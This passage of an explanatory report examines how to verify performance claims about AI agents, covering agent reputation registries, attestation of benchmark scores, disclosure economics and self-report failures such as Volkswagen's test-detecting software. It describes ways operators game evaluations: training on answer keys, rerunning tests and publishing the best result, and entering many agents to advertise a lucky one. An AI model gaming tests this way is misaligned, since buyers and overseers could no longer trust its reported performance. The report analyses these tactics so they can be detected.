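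A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct, without revealing its secret inputs. The refund operator could publish a hash of its model's weights, run the model on an agreed set of requests, and prove that this model produced the stated score, all without showing anyone the weights. However, generating such a proof takes far more computing than running the model.

The hardware method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The processor signs a statement identifying the program that ran, and the program can include the model's hash and the score in its output. This method takes much less computation, but the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has broken the protection.

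Either method could stop the operator from changing the score afterwards or substituting a better model during the test. But the operator could still choose easy requests, train the model on the answers, or run the test ten times and publish only the best proof. If the answer key is faulty, even a valid proof that the agent matched 95% of it would not help the shop. The shop would also need new proofs during normal service to know that the same model, with the same prompts and tools, was handling its customers' requests.

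### What happened in human marketplaces

Even if every rating came from a real customer, reputation scores could still be misleading, as they were on eBay. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that sellers' ratings averaged more than 99% positive. Many buyers who had a bad experience left no rating and stopped using eBay. Dispute records have a similar gap, because most people with a good case never appear in them.

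The researchers addressed this by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, including those without a rating. If two refund agents each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, both appear to satisfy 99% of customers. But if the first has had 150 customers and the second 1,000, the share of sales with a positive rating is 66% for the first and about 10% for the second. In an experiment, eBay moved sellers with a higher share up the search results for randomly chosen buyers, and those buyers were more likely to return to eBay.

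ERC-8004 doesn't record how many jobs an agent has done, so nobody can calculate this share from its ratings alone. Payment records could in principle supply the total, but Xiong and colleagues often couldn't tell which agent a payment was for, because several agents shared an account or the money passed through a marketplace.

Customers who do leave ratings may also be too generous. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market where the share of workers receiving a perfect rating rose from about a third in 2007 to about 85% in 2016. Employers knew that a lower rating could hurt a worker's chances of another job. Private ratings did not rise in the same way, but they too became more generous when the platform began to show them in aggregate to future employers.

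Software customers might not be subject to this pressure, and their owners could program them to rate every job, so missing ratings would no longer be a problem. But a program can usually measure only whether an answer arrived and how quickly. It could give the refund agent full marks for speed even if every decision was wrong. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that agents have so far rarely left feedback for other agents.

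### Would the proposed repairs work?

#### Requiring payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or some other verifiable interaction. This would stop people from rating agents at random, but an operator could still hire its own agent and rate it. If it bought 100 decisions from itself at $1 each, it would get the $100 back and lose only the fees. A marketplace that kept a 10% commission would raise the cost to at least $10.

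The existing payment records give reason for caution about relying on proof of payment. On Base, 770 ratings included a declared proof of payment, and 92.6% of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The researchers traced 669 real payments, 668 of which had gone through one marketplace's escrow account. Either coordinated reviewers had paid for jobs, perhaps from their own agents, or the method had flagged ordinary customers whose accounts shared a funder.

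#### Limiting each reviewer's influence

One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, so limiting each reviewer's influence would obviously help. Using the median instead of the average would also make a single absurd rating harmless. Neither measure is enough when new accounts are cheap, so Xiong and colleagues suggest a limit for each group of accounts with a common funder. But if that funder is an exchange, thousands of honest customers could have to share one reviewer's influence, while a careful attacker could get more by funding accounts from several exchanges.

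Rewarding long records has a similar weakness. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for combining scores across blockchains, would halve the score of an agent with one rating and apply no discount to an agent with 1,024 or more. At Base's median fee, 1,024 fake ratings would cost less than $3.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money a false reputation can put at risk. Each participant sets a limit on how far it trusts another, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these links has enough unused capacity. If honest participants extend a total of $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, those participants can have at most $20 at risk at any one time, even if the fraudster creates 10,000 more accounts. The limit held in the researchers' simulated attacks. It protects a buyer's money but doesn't show how often the agent is right.

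#### Deposits that operators can lose

An operator could also put up a deposit that it loses if the agent fails. This deters careless work only if the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it exceeds what the operator saves by being careless. If the operator saves $2 on a refund decision and one error in 20 leads to a penalty, the deposit at risk for that decision has to be more than $40.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, the developers of AgentChain describe a system in which anyone can challenge a computation during a set period. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, the system checks that step, and the loser forfeits a deposit. This works when each step has one correct result. Such a check could show that the refund agent ran its program properly, but not that the program reached a fair decision.

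*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes combining deposits with a separate record for each type of work, and giving expert review more weight than an automated check. An agent with 500 successful debugging jobs would get no credit for them when it applied to do a security audit. That suits the refund agent, since skill with late returns may not carry over to suspected fraud. The researchers have not tested the design. They say collusion between agents and checkers is an open problem, as is the treatment of newcomers.

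#### Permanent public track records

Forecasting allows a better kind of registry, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest in which agents estimate the probabilities of events on Polymarket, a prediction market. Each agent first publishes a hash of its forecasts combined with a secret code. After the deadline it reveals both, and the system checks that they match the hash, so an agent can't copy a rival's forecasts or change its own. The forecasts and scores stay on a blockchain, where anyone can recalculate the results. By contrast, readers of ForecastBench, which Epoch AI describes as a continuously updated benchmark, rely on the organiser's records.

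The score for each forecast is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the agent's probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an agent forecasts 80%, the market price implies 60%, and the event happens, the agent scores 0.04 and the market 0.16, so the agent's edge on that question is 0.12.

An average edge over the market is likely to be much smaller, and it takes a long record to detect. If half of the events happen and the agent's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points, the number of forecasts needed is about

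*n* = 0.139/*a*²

where *a* is the true average edge. An edge of 0.02 requires about 350 forecasts and an edge of 0.01 about 1,400, for an 80% chance of detecting it in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also publish a ranking with the names of well-known models, but the scores come from a simulation and say nothing about those models, although the paper's introduction calls the evaluation live.

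They argue that a developer cannot selectively report results from such a record. That is true of a single account, but a developer can open several. If a developer enters 20 agents with no edge and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% test. The developer can then advertise that agent's unaltered record without mentioning the other 19. A buyer would need to know about every account the developer had entered, or see how the chosen agent did on new questions.

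The refund operator could seal its agent's decisions as the forecasts were sealed, by publishing a hash of them before the laboratory released its reviewers' answers. It could not then change a decision to match those answers, though the reviewers would still have to supply them.

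## What rules do rating schemes apply to unverified claims?

A website that rates refund agents would have independent results for some of them, only operators' own figures for others, and nothing for the rest. It would need one rule for unverified figures and another for missing ones, and operators will adjust what they publish to suit those rules. Economists worked out the basic incentives in the early 1980s by asking how a sensible buyer should interpret a seller's silence and how far to trust a seller's claims.

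### Silence from a seller who could prove a claim

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who knows a product's quality and can make any statement about it that the buyer can check after the sale. The seller gains nothing by lying, because buyers ignore any statement without a guarantee, but it may reveal as little as it likes. Grossman's example is a sealed box that could hold up to 100 apples. A seller who promises at least six must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has no apples.

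The argument also applies to refund agents. Suppose four operators have agents that decide 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of requests correctly. The shop knows these four levels but not which agent has which. Each operator can prove its own figure for free, and the shop will pay an extra $1,000 a year for each percentage point of accuracy it expects.

| Agents whose operators are silent | What the shop expects from a silent operator | Who gains by publishing |
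|---|---|---|
| 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% | 87.5% | The operators at 90% and 95% |
| 80%, 85% | 82.5% | The operator at 85% |
| 80% | 80% | Nobody |

The shop ends up knowing all four figures, even though one operator published nothing. Grossman's buyers skip the intermediate steps and assume the worst, and he shows that this forces even a monopolist to disclose everything. Similarly, if an operator makes a vague claim such as "at least 85%", the shop should assume 85%.

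Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal data but can't misreport it. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is full disclosure. Milgrom gives two conditions for this result: communication costs nothing, and the buyer can detect any withholding. The second condition fails when a developer runs dozens of benchmarks and publishes ten, because readers don't know what else it ran.

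If operators must pay $4,000 a year for an independent test to prove their figures, those at 90% and 95% still publish. Publishing would raise the shop's estimate of the operator at 85% by only 2.5 points, worth $2,500, so that operator stays silent, as does the one at 80%, and the shop can no longer tell the two apart.

The argument also assumes that the seller knows the quality, which may not be true for a new AI agent. Suppose that half of the operators at each level have never tested their agents, and that proof is free for the others. Two-thirds of the silent operators then have no test result to hide, and the shop should expect 85.8% from a silent one. An operator whose agent scored 85% therefore does slightly better by staying silent. A rater could restore some of the pressure to disclose by making every operator state whether it has run the test.

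When quality is too costly to verify, Grossman suggests a warranty against something the buyer can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. The refund operator could promise to pay the shop $40 for each wrong decision. That would cost an operator with 95% accuracy an average of $2 per decision, and one with 88% accuracy $4.80, so the shop could learn something from a refusal to make the promise. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a payout depends only on the seller's quality. Here it would also depend on how hard the shop looked for errors and who ruled on the disputed ones.

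### Are people sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for guessing accurately, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. They had good reason to, because their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback.

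In the example with four refund agents, a shop that expected 85% from a silent operator would overpay the operator at 80% by $5,000 a year. The players in the experiment were not professional buyers, who might do better. But shops seldom find out which refund decisions were wrong, so they may not get the feedback that would teach them to be sceptical. A rater can help by clearly marking that an operator gave no figure, instead of leaving a blank that readers overlook.

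### A claim that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a better-informed party who can say anything to a listener. In equilibrium, the listener learns only a range that contains the truth. The ranges get narrower, and the message more useful, as the two parties' interests get closer.

In a standard version of the model, each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the shop's estimate and the estimate that side wants. Suppose the agent's accuracy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80% and 100%. The shop wants its estimate to be correct, while the operator wants it to be 2 points too high, which would win the operator a better price without disappointing the shop so badly that it cancels. The shop can't trust an exact figure from the operator, because every operator would inflate it.

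At most, the shop can learn whether the accuracy is above or below 86%. It should expect 93% after a strong message and 83% after a weak one. An operator at 86% would like the shop to believe 88%, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. Operators above 86% prefer the strong message and those below prefer the weak one, so no operator gains by switching.

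To generalise, put accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and call the operator's preferred exaggeration *b*. With two messages, the boundary between them is at ½ − 2*b*. The largest possible number of ranges is the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

If the operator wants to exaggerate by only 0.2 points (*b* = 0.01), it can tell the shop which of seven ranges the truth falls in. If it wants to exaggerate by 5 points or more (*b* ≥ 0.25), there is only one range, so the shop learns nothing. The shop also learns nothing from an operator that profits from every extra point the shop believes, however disappointed the shop is later, because that operator would send the strongest message whatever the truth.

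Most AI claims fall between these two models. A customer could check them at some expense, and the law punishes some false ones. Rating schemes' rules either make checking more likely or change how readers see an unchecked figure.

### Labelling the figure

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its owner, the industry consortium MLCommons, reviews results that its members and test partners submit. A company can also run a benchmark without a review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require it to put the word "unverified" next to each score and add a legible footnote with the text "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." The company must also name the benchmark version and the system it tested.

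Companies may compare MLPerf scores only with scores from compatible versions of the same benchmark. If one score is verified and the other is not, a footnote must warn that the unverified one may come from inconsistent methods. Companies that did not submit results must wait two weeks after the official publication date for that version before they publish their own, so the reviewed results come out first.

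A company that breaks the rules has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can demand corrections, announce the violation publicly or bar the company from future reviews. If the company keeps offending, MLCommons may permanently mark its results as non-compliant. MLCommons can impose these terms because it owns the MLPerf trademark, so a shopkeepers' association with no rights over the test would have less power over a refund operator.

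The "unverified" label lets a company publish an early result honestly while giving it a reason to seek a review. But the label doesn't distinguish a careful measurement from a wild exaggeration, and readers may overlook it. In a report on new Nvidia hardware, AIwire (2025) described a figure of nearly 900,000 tokens per second as unverified but added that no other system had come close, and many readers will remember only that comparison.

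A user pointed out on GitHub that the timing rules also have gaps. A company that has submitted a result for one benchmark might count as a submitter, which would let it publish an unverified result for another without waiting two weeks. It could apparently also publish unverified results for the previous version at any time, even during the review of the new one.

MLCommons is stricter with AILuminate, its benchmark for the safety of AI systems. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit companies from publishing any unofficial result. One of the practice tests uses the same private evaluator as the official test, so without the ban a company could practise repeatedly and advertise its best run. But the public learns nothing from AILuminate about a system without an official result, even if its developer has tested it carefully.

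### Putting self-assessments in a separate tier

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes a public registry that sorts companies by who assessed their security controls. A company at Level 1 completes a questionnaire about its own controls. Level 2 adds a third-party assessment, such as ISO/IEC 27001 certification for information security or a SOC 2 report. STAR for AI has the same two levels, with a questionnaire about AI controls. Its Level 2 began in November 2025 with ISO/IEC 42001, and companies can now also qualify through ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2.

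The low tier gives small companies a cheap way to start and an incentive to move up. It also stops a self-assessment from passing as an audit, but the tiers achieve little if buyers notice only that a company has a STAR listing and don't check its level.

In 2025 the Alliance made Level 1 harder to interpret by introducing Valid-AI-ted, which Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes as an automated quality check that uses a language model. A company that passes gets a badge on its listing. If the refund operator writes that a manager approves every release, the program can check whether that answer is clear and complete, but it can't tell from a questionnaire whether the manager actually does so. The program also suggests improvements, so a company with poor controls might pass by learning to describe them better.

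A shop should therefore treat a Level 1 listing with the badge as a well-written self-assessment. A rater of refund agents could use the same structure, with one tier for operators' own accuracy figures and another for independent tests.

### Marking or estimating a missing figure

CDP, a non-profit organisation, asks companies to report their effects on the environment and grades the answers. For years it gave an F to companies that did not respond when investors asked them to report. More than 29,500 companies received an F in 2022, according to *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (Portala, 2022).

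An F puts pressure on companies to answer, since any scored response gets a better grade. But it looks like a judgment of the company's environmental record, and CDP had to explain that the grade was "not a reflection of a company’s environmental stewardship". The large number of Fs suggests that many companies minded the grade less than the work of completing the questionnaire, or thought few of their customers would notice.

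CDP has since dropped the F. In the 2025 scoring round, with results due for publication in January 2026, grades run from A to D−, and a company that gave no answer or too little information is marked "Did not disclose", according to CDP. The new label is more accurate than an F, though it may be less embarrassing. CDP may also leave a company unscored for answering late or in a language it doesn't score, so a missing score doesn't necessarily mean the company failed to disclose.

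CDP grades companies that do respond solely on their own responses, apart from some attachments that its method allows, and states that the grades reflect the quality and maturity of disclosure rather than absolute environmental performance. A heavy polluter with a thorough response could therefore get a higher grade than a cleaner company with an incomplete one. If a rater graded refund agents this way, an operator could earn a B by documenting an agent that is often wrong.

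#### Filling the gap with an estimate

Firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters often need a figure even when a company hasn't published one. For example, an investor can't add up the emissions of the companies in a fund without a number for each. Raters such as MSCI therefore estimate missing emissions from information such as the company's industry and size. Practice varies for other kinds of missing data. Some raters give no points for an unanswered question, and others fill in a value from similar companies.

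An estimate that looks fair can discourage operators from publishing their figures. Suppose four refund agents have figures of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and only the operator at 80% doesn't publish. If the rater fills in each missing figure with the average of the published ones, the worst agent is credited with 90%. The operator at 85% now does better by withdrawing its figure, because it would be credited with 92.5%. The operator at 90% then has the same reason to withdraw. In the end, only the operator at 95% publishes, and the rater credits all four agents with 95%.

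This is the disclosure argument in reverse, and it happens because the rater assumes that operators that publish nothing resemble those that publish. A deliberately low estimate would avoid this. If the rater assumed 80% accuracy for every silent operator, any operator with a better agent would gain by publishing, as long as proof was cheap. The rater should also mark the number as an estimate. Otherwise a shop might think somebody had measured the agent's accuracy, and an excellent but untested agent would seem to have failed a test.

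### Acting after a figure fails

The other option is to accept self-reported figures and penalize organizations whose figures turn out to be wrong. U.S. News, which publishes the best-known ranking of American universities, relies heavily on data that the universities supply. Columbia University shared second place in the ranking published in September 2021. The following February, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, published an analysis disputing several of the university's figures. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but Thaddeus estimated from its class listings that the share was between 63% and 67%.

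In July 2022, U.S. News removed Columbia from the ranking because the university had not substantiated some of its data. In September, Columbia admitted mistakes and published a new figure of 57%. U.S. News ranked it 18th that month, using information from other sources.

Removal stops readers from relying on a doubtful figure, and the publicity makes it a serious penalty for a famous university. But it works only if somebody finds the error. In this case, an employee with no duty to check found it by using class listings, and many operators of AI systems would keep comparable records private. Removal also leaves buyers without any figure. If a rater removed the operator of a refund agent that was 92% accurate instead of the claimed 95%, shops might choose a worse agent that nobody had examined.

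#### Correcting the rating

The Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), a trade association of manufacturers, checks the ratings that manufacturers in its certification programme give their own equipment, such as how efficiently an air conditioner cools. AHRI has an independent laboratory test a selection of models, and manufacturers can challenge a competitor's rating. If a model fails, its maker has to lower the rating or withdraw the model from the programme. AHRI's directory shows a lowered rating beside the old one, which it marks "WAS".

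Buyers get a usable number and can see that the manufacturer didn't lower it voluntarily. Showing this is better than silently replacing the figure, because it lets buyers know to be careful with the manufacturer's other ratings.

The threat deters exaggeration only to the extent that testing is likely to catch it. If a manufacturer exaggerated the ratings of ten models and the laboratory tested one model in five each year, the manufacturer would expect to lose two of the false ratings in the first year and keep eight. Restoring the true figure may not be enough of a penalty to deter this. Challenges from rivals add some risk, and a scheme could add more by retesting the manufacturer's other models at the manufacturer's expense.

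AHRI also benefits from a stable product. The model tested in the laboratory is usually the same one being sold, and it can stay on sale for years. The operator of a refund agent could respond to a failed test by releasing a new version the same day and claiming that the correction no longer applied. The rater would have to keep the operator's history visible across versions.

### The legal rule in American advertising

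An operator that advertises in the United States needs evidence for its objective claims whether or not it joins a rating scheme. FTC (1984), a policy statement that still sets out the rule, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. The reasoning is that such a claim implies some support, and that people would rely on it less if they knew there was none.

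An operator that advertises that tests prove 95% accuracy must have tests that show this. If the advertisement doesn't mention evidence, the amount required depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A tool that detects cancer would therefore need stronger evidence than one that suggests film titles. The rule also covers claims that a reasonable reading of the advertisement implies.

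An operator that advertises 95% without evidence breaks the law even if a later test confirms the figure. The FTC may consider the later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, how adequate the earlier evidence was, or how broad an order to impose, but it will not wait while a company creates the evidence it should already have had. Approval from an industry body does not protect the operator either.

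The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* restates the requirement that companies have "competent and reliable evidence" for a claim when they make it. A company that receives the notice and then knowingly breaks this rule can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

None of this requires an outside check. The operator's own test can be a reasonable basis if it is sound, so a lawful figure may still be unverified. The shop usually can't see the evidence and can't assume that the agency has seen it. "The world's best refund agent" may also fall outside the rule, because it is too vague to be an objective claim. Grossman used a similar boast by a doctor to show what a buyer cannot verify.

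#### AI cases

Besides the case against Workado's AI detector, the agency completed several settlements in 2025 over what AI products could do:

- IntelliVision had advertised face recognition software as highly accurate and free of racial and gender bias. The agency alleged that it lacked evidence for these claims. The order became final in January.
- DoNotPay had sold what it called a robot lawyer. The agency alleged that the company had not tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, and the order became final in February.
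- accessiBe had claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet the main accessibility guidelines for people with disabilities. It agreed to pay $1 million, and the order became final in April.

In each case, the agency objected to a specific promise about performance, without needing a special law on AI. But these were settlements, so no court ruled on how much testing an AI claim needs. In December 2025, the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, saying the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. That order concerned how people might misuse a product, so cancelling it did not weaken the rule on evidence for advertised accuracy. The other orders still bound the companies in 2026, because such orders normally last 20 years.

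### Claims that expire with each version

Most of these rules come from fields in which a yearly check is enough, but an operator may replace the model in its refund agent every month. If an independent test takes two weeks, each new version will be unverified for about half the time it is in use, even when the operator orders the test on the day of release. Benchmarks change too. MLPerf's training suite reached version 6.0 in June 2026 and gained two benchmarks (MLCommons, 2026).

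A rater has to attach every figure to a version and decide what to show until the next test is finished. It could carry the old score forward with a clear date, but an update can make an agent worse. It could also show the operator's new figure as unverified next to the last verified one. The second approach gives buyers more information and gives the operator a reason to pay for a test, since only a test can remove the "unverified" label.

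| Rule | Treatment of an unchecked or failed figure | Does it suit AI claims that expire with each version? |
|---|---|---|
| Label (MLPerf) | Publish it with the word "unverified" | Yes, if the label also names the version |
| Ban on unofficial results (AILuminate) | Keep it out of public view | Only if official tests are quick, since a new version has no public score until then |
| Separate tier (STAR) | List self-assessments below outside audits | Yes, if an update sends the agent back to the lower tier until a retest |
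| Mark for non-disclosure (CDP) | State that the company did not disclose | Yes, for a new version with no published result |
| Estimate (ESG raters) | Fill the gap with a calculated value | Only as a low, clearly marked stopgap; the old version's score may be too high |
| Removal (U.S. News) | Take the company out of the ranking | For false or unsupported figures, but too harsh for a version that is merely untested |
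| Correction (AHRI) | Show the tested rating beside the old one | Only if tests are fast and the operator's record carries over to new versions |
| Evidence before advertising (FTC) | Treat a claim without a reasonable basis as unlawful | Yes in principle, because evidence about an old version may not support a claim about the new one; enforcement usually comes much later |

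## What happened when certification schemes relied on self-reports?

The people who run schemes that accept self-reported figures seldom learn how many of those figures are wrong. There is evidence on this for appliance labels, nursing-home ratings, official figures for cars, and the cybersecurity scores of American defence contractors. The results range from a batch of appliances with one failure in 60 to a car that emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of a pollutant.

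### ENERGY STAR

ENERGY STAR is a voluntary label that the US government gives to energy-efficient products such as refrigerators and computers. Before 2011, most manufacturers measured their products' energy use themselves and sent in the figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested this system by setting up four fake companies and seeking the label for 20 products that did not exist.

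GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15 of the products, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and it approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a heat pump, although the claimed efficiency was higher than that of any product then on the programme's list.

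Only four of the 20 products needed an outside check. The check worked for two of them because the programme insisted on verification by a firm it had chosen. For another, GAO got round the requirement by simply stating that the product met an ozone safety standard.

The investigation showed that a dishonest company could easily get the label, but it did not measure how many real companies were dishonest. In 2009 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the programme with the Department of Energy, had tested 60 labelled products and found that all but one met the standard. Officials told GAO that tests of products already on sale, along with policing by the industry, kept manufacturers honest. But the EPA did no such tests from 1992 to 2001 and tested only 244 models from 2002 to 2009, by which time the list had grown to more than 40,000.

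Since 1 January 2011, a new product has needed approval from an outside certifier, based on tests by an EPA-recognised laboratory. According to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), certifiers also had to retest a share of their approved models every year. They had to pick at least half of these models at random and take the units from a shop or warehouse wherever possible. The manufacturer could not choose which unit was tested.

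About 10,000 new products went through certification in the first five months, so the requirement did not halt the programme. GAO finished its review before the expanded retesting had begun and could not say whether labelled products had become more efficient. Some manufacturers told GAO that they might take part less because of the cost of certification, but GAO interviewed only 23 manufacturers, and the EPA did not track how many left.

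Private companies still do the testing, according to Michigan Public (2026), but responsibility for the Energy Star programme is moving between agencies. The Trump administration tried to end the programme's funding in 2025. Congress instead provided at least $33 million for the 2026 fiscal year, Facilities Dive reported. In March 2026, the *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (EPA and DOE, 2026) reassigned the two agencies' duties and moved primary oversight to the Department of Energy. The agencies were still finalising the transition in September, according to *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026).

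The department already enforces mandatory efficiency standards for many of the same appliances. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond found little public evidence of that enforcement in the 14 months before March 2026, when the department sued a manufacturer. Later checks deter exaggeration only if the responsible agency keeps doing them.

### Nursing-home star ratings

The US government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. The ratings combine inspections, staffing levels and measures of residents' health. Government inspectors carried out the inspections, but the homes reported their own staffing, on a form covering the two weeks before the yearly inspection.

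A New York Times investigation in 2014 drew attention to how easily nursing homes could inflate their ratings. By then, a 2010 law had required the government to collect staffing data from payrolls. Homes had to start submitting daily hours in 2016, and the data replaced the old form in the ratings in April 2018. Kaiser Health News compared the two sources that year for more than 14,000 homes. The payroll records showed lower staffing at seven in ten, and the average decrease was 12%.

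Some of the old figures may have been accurate for the two weeks they covered. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (Health Affairs, 2019) found that homes increased their staffing around inspections and reduced it afterwards, and that staffing also fell at weekends. An accurate report of an unusually good fortnight would still have misled families about the rest of the year. A refund operator would mislead the shop in the same way by reporting its agent's accuracy for its easiest month.

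With daily records, the government could look for gaps that the old form did not show. In July 2018 it cut the staffing rating of about one in 11 homes to one star because they had gone at least seven days in a quarter without a registered nurse on duty or had not supplied payroll data showing otherwise. In 2022 it added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the ratings. The daily records also meant more auditing for the government and more paperwork for the homes, which must file the hours of every nursing staff member for every day of the quarter.

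The homes still submit the payroll data themselves, but an auditor can compare it with wages paid. A home that reports a nonexistent nurse also has to fake a payslip.

Much of the health data has no such counterpart. A home's own staff assess its residents and record events such as bedsores and serious falls. In a 2020 study, Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry used hospital bills to identify 150,828 falls that had caused major injuries to nursing-home residents. The homes had reported only 57.5% of them, with a rate of 62.9% for long-stay residents and 47.2% for short-stay residents.

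Families can't reliably rank homes by such counts either, because a home that records every fall can look more dangerous than a worse home that records only half of its falls.

### Fuel economy and vehicle emissions

Carmakers in the United States test their own cars, usually prototypes, and report the results to the EPA, which repeats about 15–20% of the tests in its own laboratory. The penalties are heavy, and all carmakers follow the same procedure. Even so, two large errors got past these checks for years, and repeating the official laboratory test would not have been enough to find either.

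#### Hyundai and Kia

To measure fuel economy on rollers, a laboratory needs to know how much air and friction slow the car on a road. The manufacturer measures this with a coastdown test, in which a driver accelerates, shifts into neutral and lets the car slow down. Laboratories then set the rollers to match. If the manufacturer's figure is too low, every later test on the rollers will overstate fuel economy, including any test by the EPA.

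Drivers complained that their Hyundais used more fuel than listed on the label, and the EPA found a discrepancy in its own audit. In November 2012, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia lowered the figures for about 900,000 cars. Most figures fell by one or two miles per gallon, but one model's motorway figure fell by six. The companies blamed procedural errors. The EPA said they had chosen favourable coastdown results instead of averaging a large number of tests.

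In 2014 the companies agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and give up emissions credits worth more than $200 million, in a settlement covering 1.2 million cars. They also agreed to pay owners up to $395 million and had to reorganise their testing. The EPA tightened its guidance on coastdown tests the following year.

A laboratory that accepts the refund operator's definition of a correct decision can carry over an error in the same way.

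#### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's software recognised the official test by monitoring the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on only when these matched the test procedure, so the cars would have kept passing however often the test was repeated.

The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. In 2013 they used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit, so ordinary driving could not explain the other two results.

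Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled the cars. California's regulator retested them and found little improvement. The regulator and the EPA refused to approve the company's next diesel models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The study that exposed it reportedly cost less than $100,000. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In the United States alone, the company agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion and later to $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

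From 2017 the European Union required new diesel and petrol models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as one in the laboratory. The road test initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Even so, later measurements showed much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the new rules than from earlier ones.

Official fuel figures still come from laboratory tests, but new cars in the EU now carry meters that record how much fuel they use. In 2024 the European Commission used data from these meters to report that petrol and diesel cars used roughly 20% more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures. That gap could arise without any manufacturer cheating, because it came mainly from people charging the cars less often than assumed in the test.

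### Cybersecurity at US defence contractors

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US Defense Department must follow a NIST security standard with 110 requirements. Since late 2020, contractors have had to score themselves against the standard and send the department the result. Scores start at 110, and a company loses one, three or five points for most requirements it fails, down to a minimum of −203.

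MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant the company had hired told it in July 2022 that the true figure was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The Georgia Institute of Technology paid $875,000 that year to settle allegations that included reporting a false score of 98.

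Two settlements don't establish how common inflated scores are, and prosecutors choose cases they expect to win. The Cyber AB (2026), the body that accredits CMMC assessors, told the department that self-assessment had failed across the industry. It would lose most of its purpose if the department let companies assess themselves. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive because it is embarrassing. The Cyber AB admits that its self-assessments lacked the rigour of the outside assessment that followed. It explains that IT staff are reluctant to report problems their managers may treat as poor performance. A company can therefore submit an inflated score without anybody at the top intending to lie.

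The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2019 and planned to introduce in four phases. GovDataHosting's *The Self-Assessment Grace Period Is Ending* gives the original dates.

| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments become a condition of contracts | In force |
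| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside certification for most contracts involving sensitive information | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment for the most sensitive work | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | Full rollout | Suspended |

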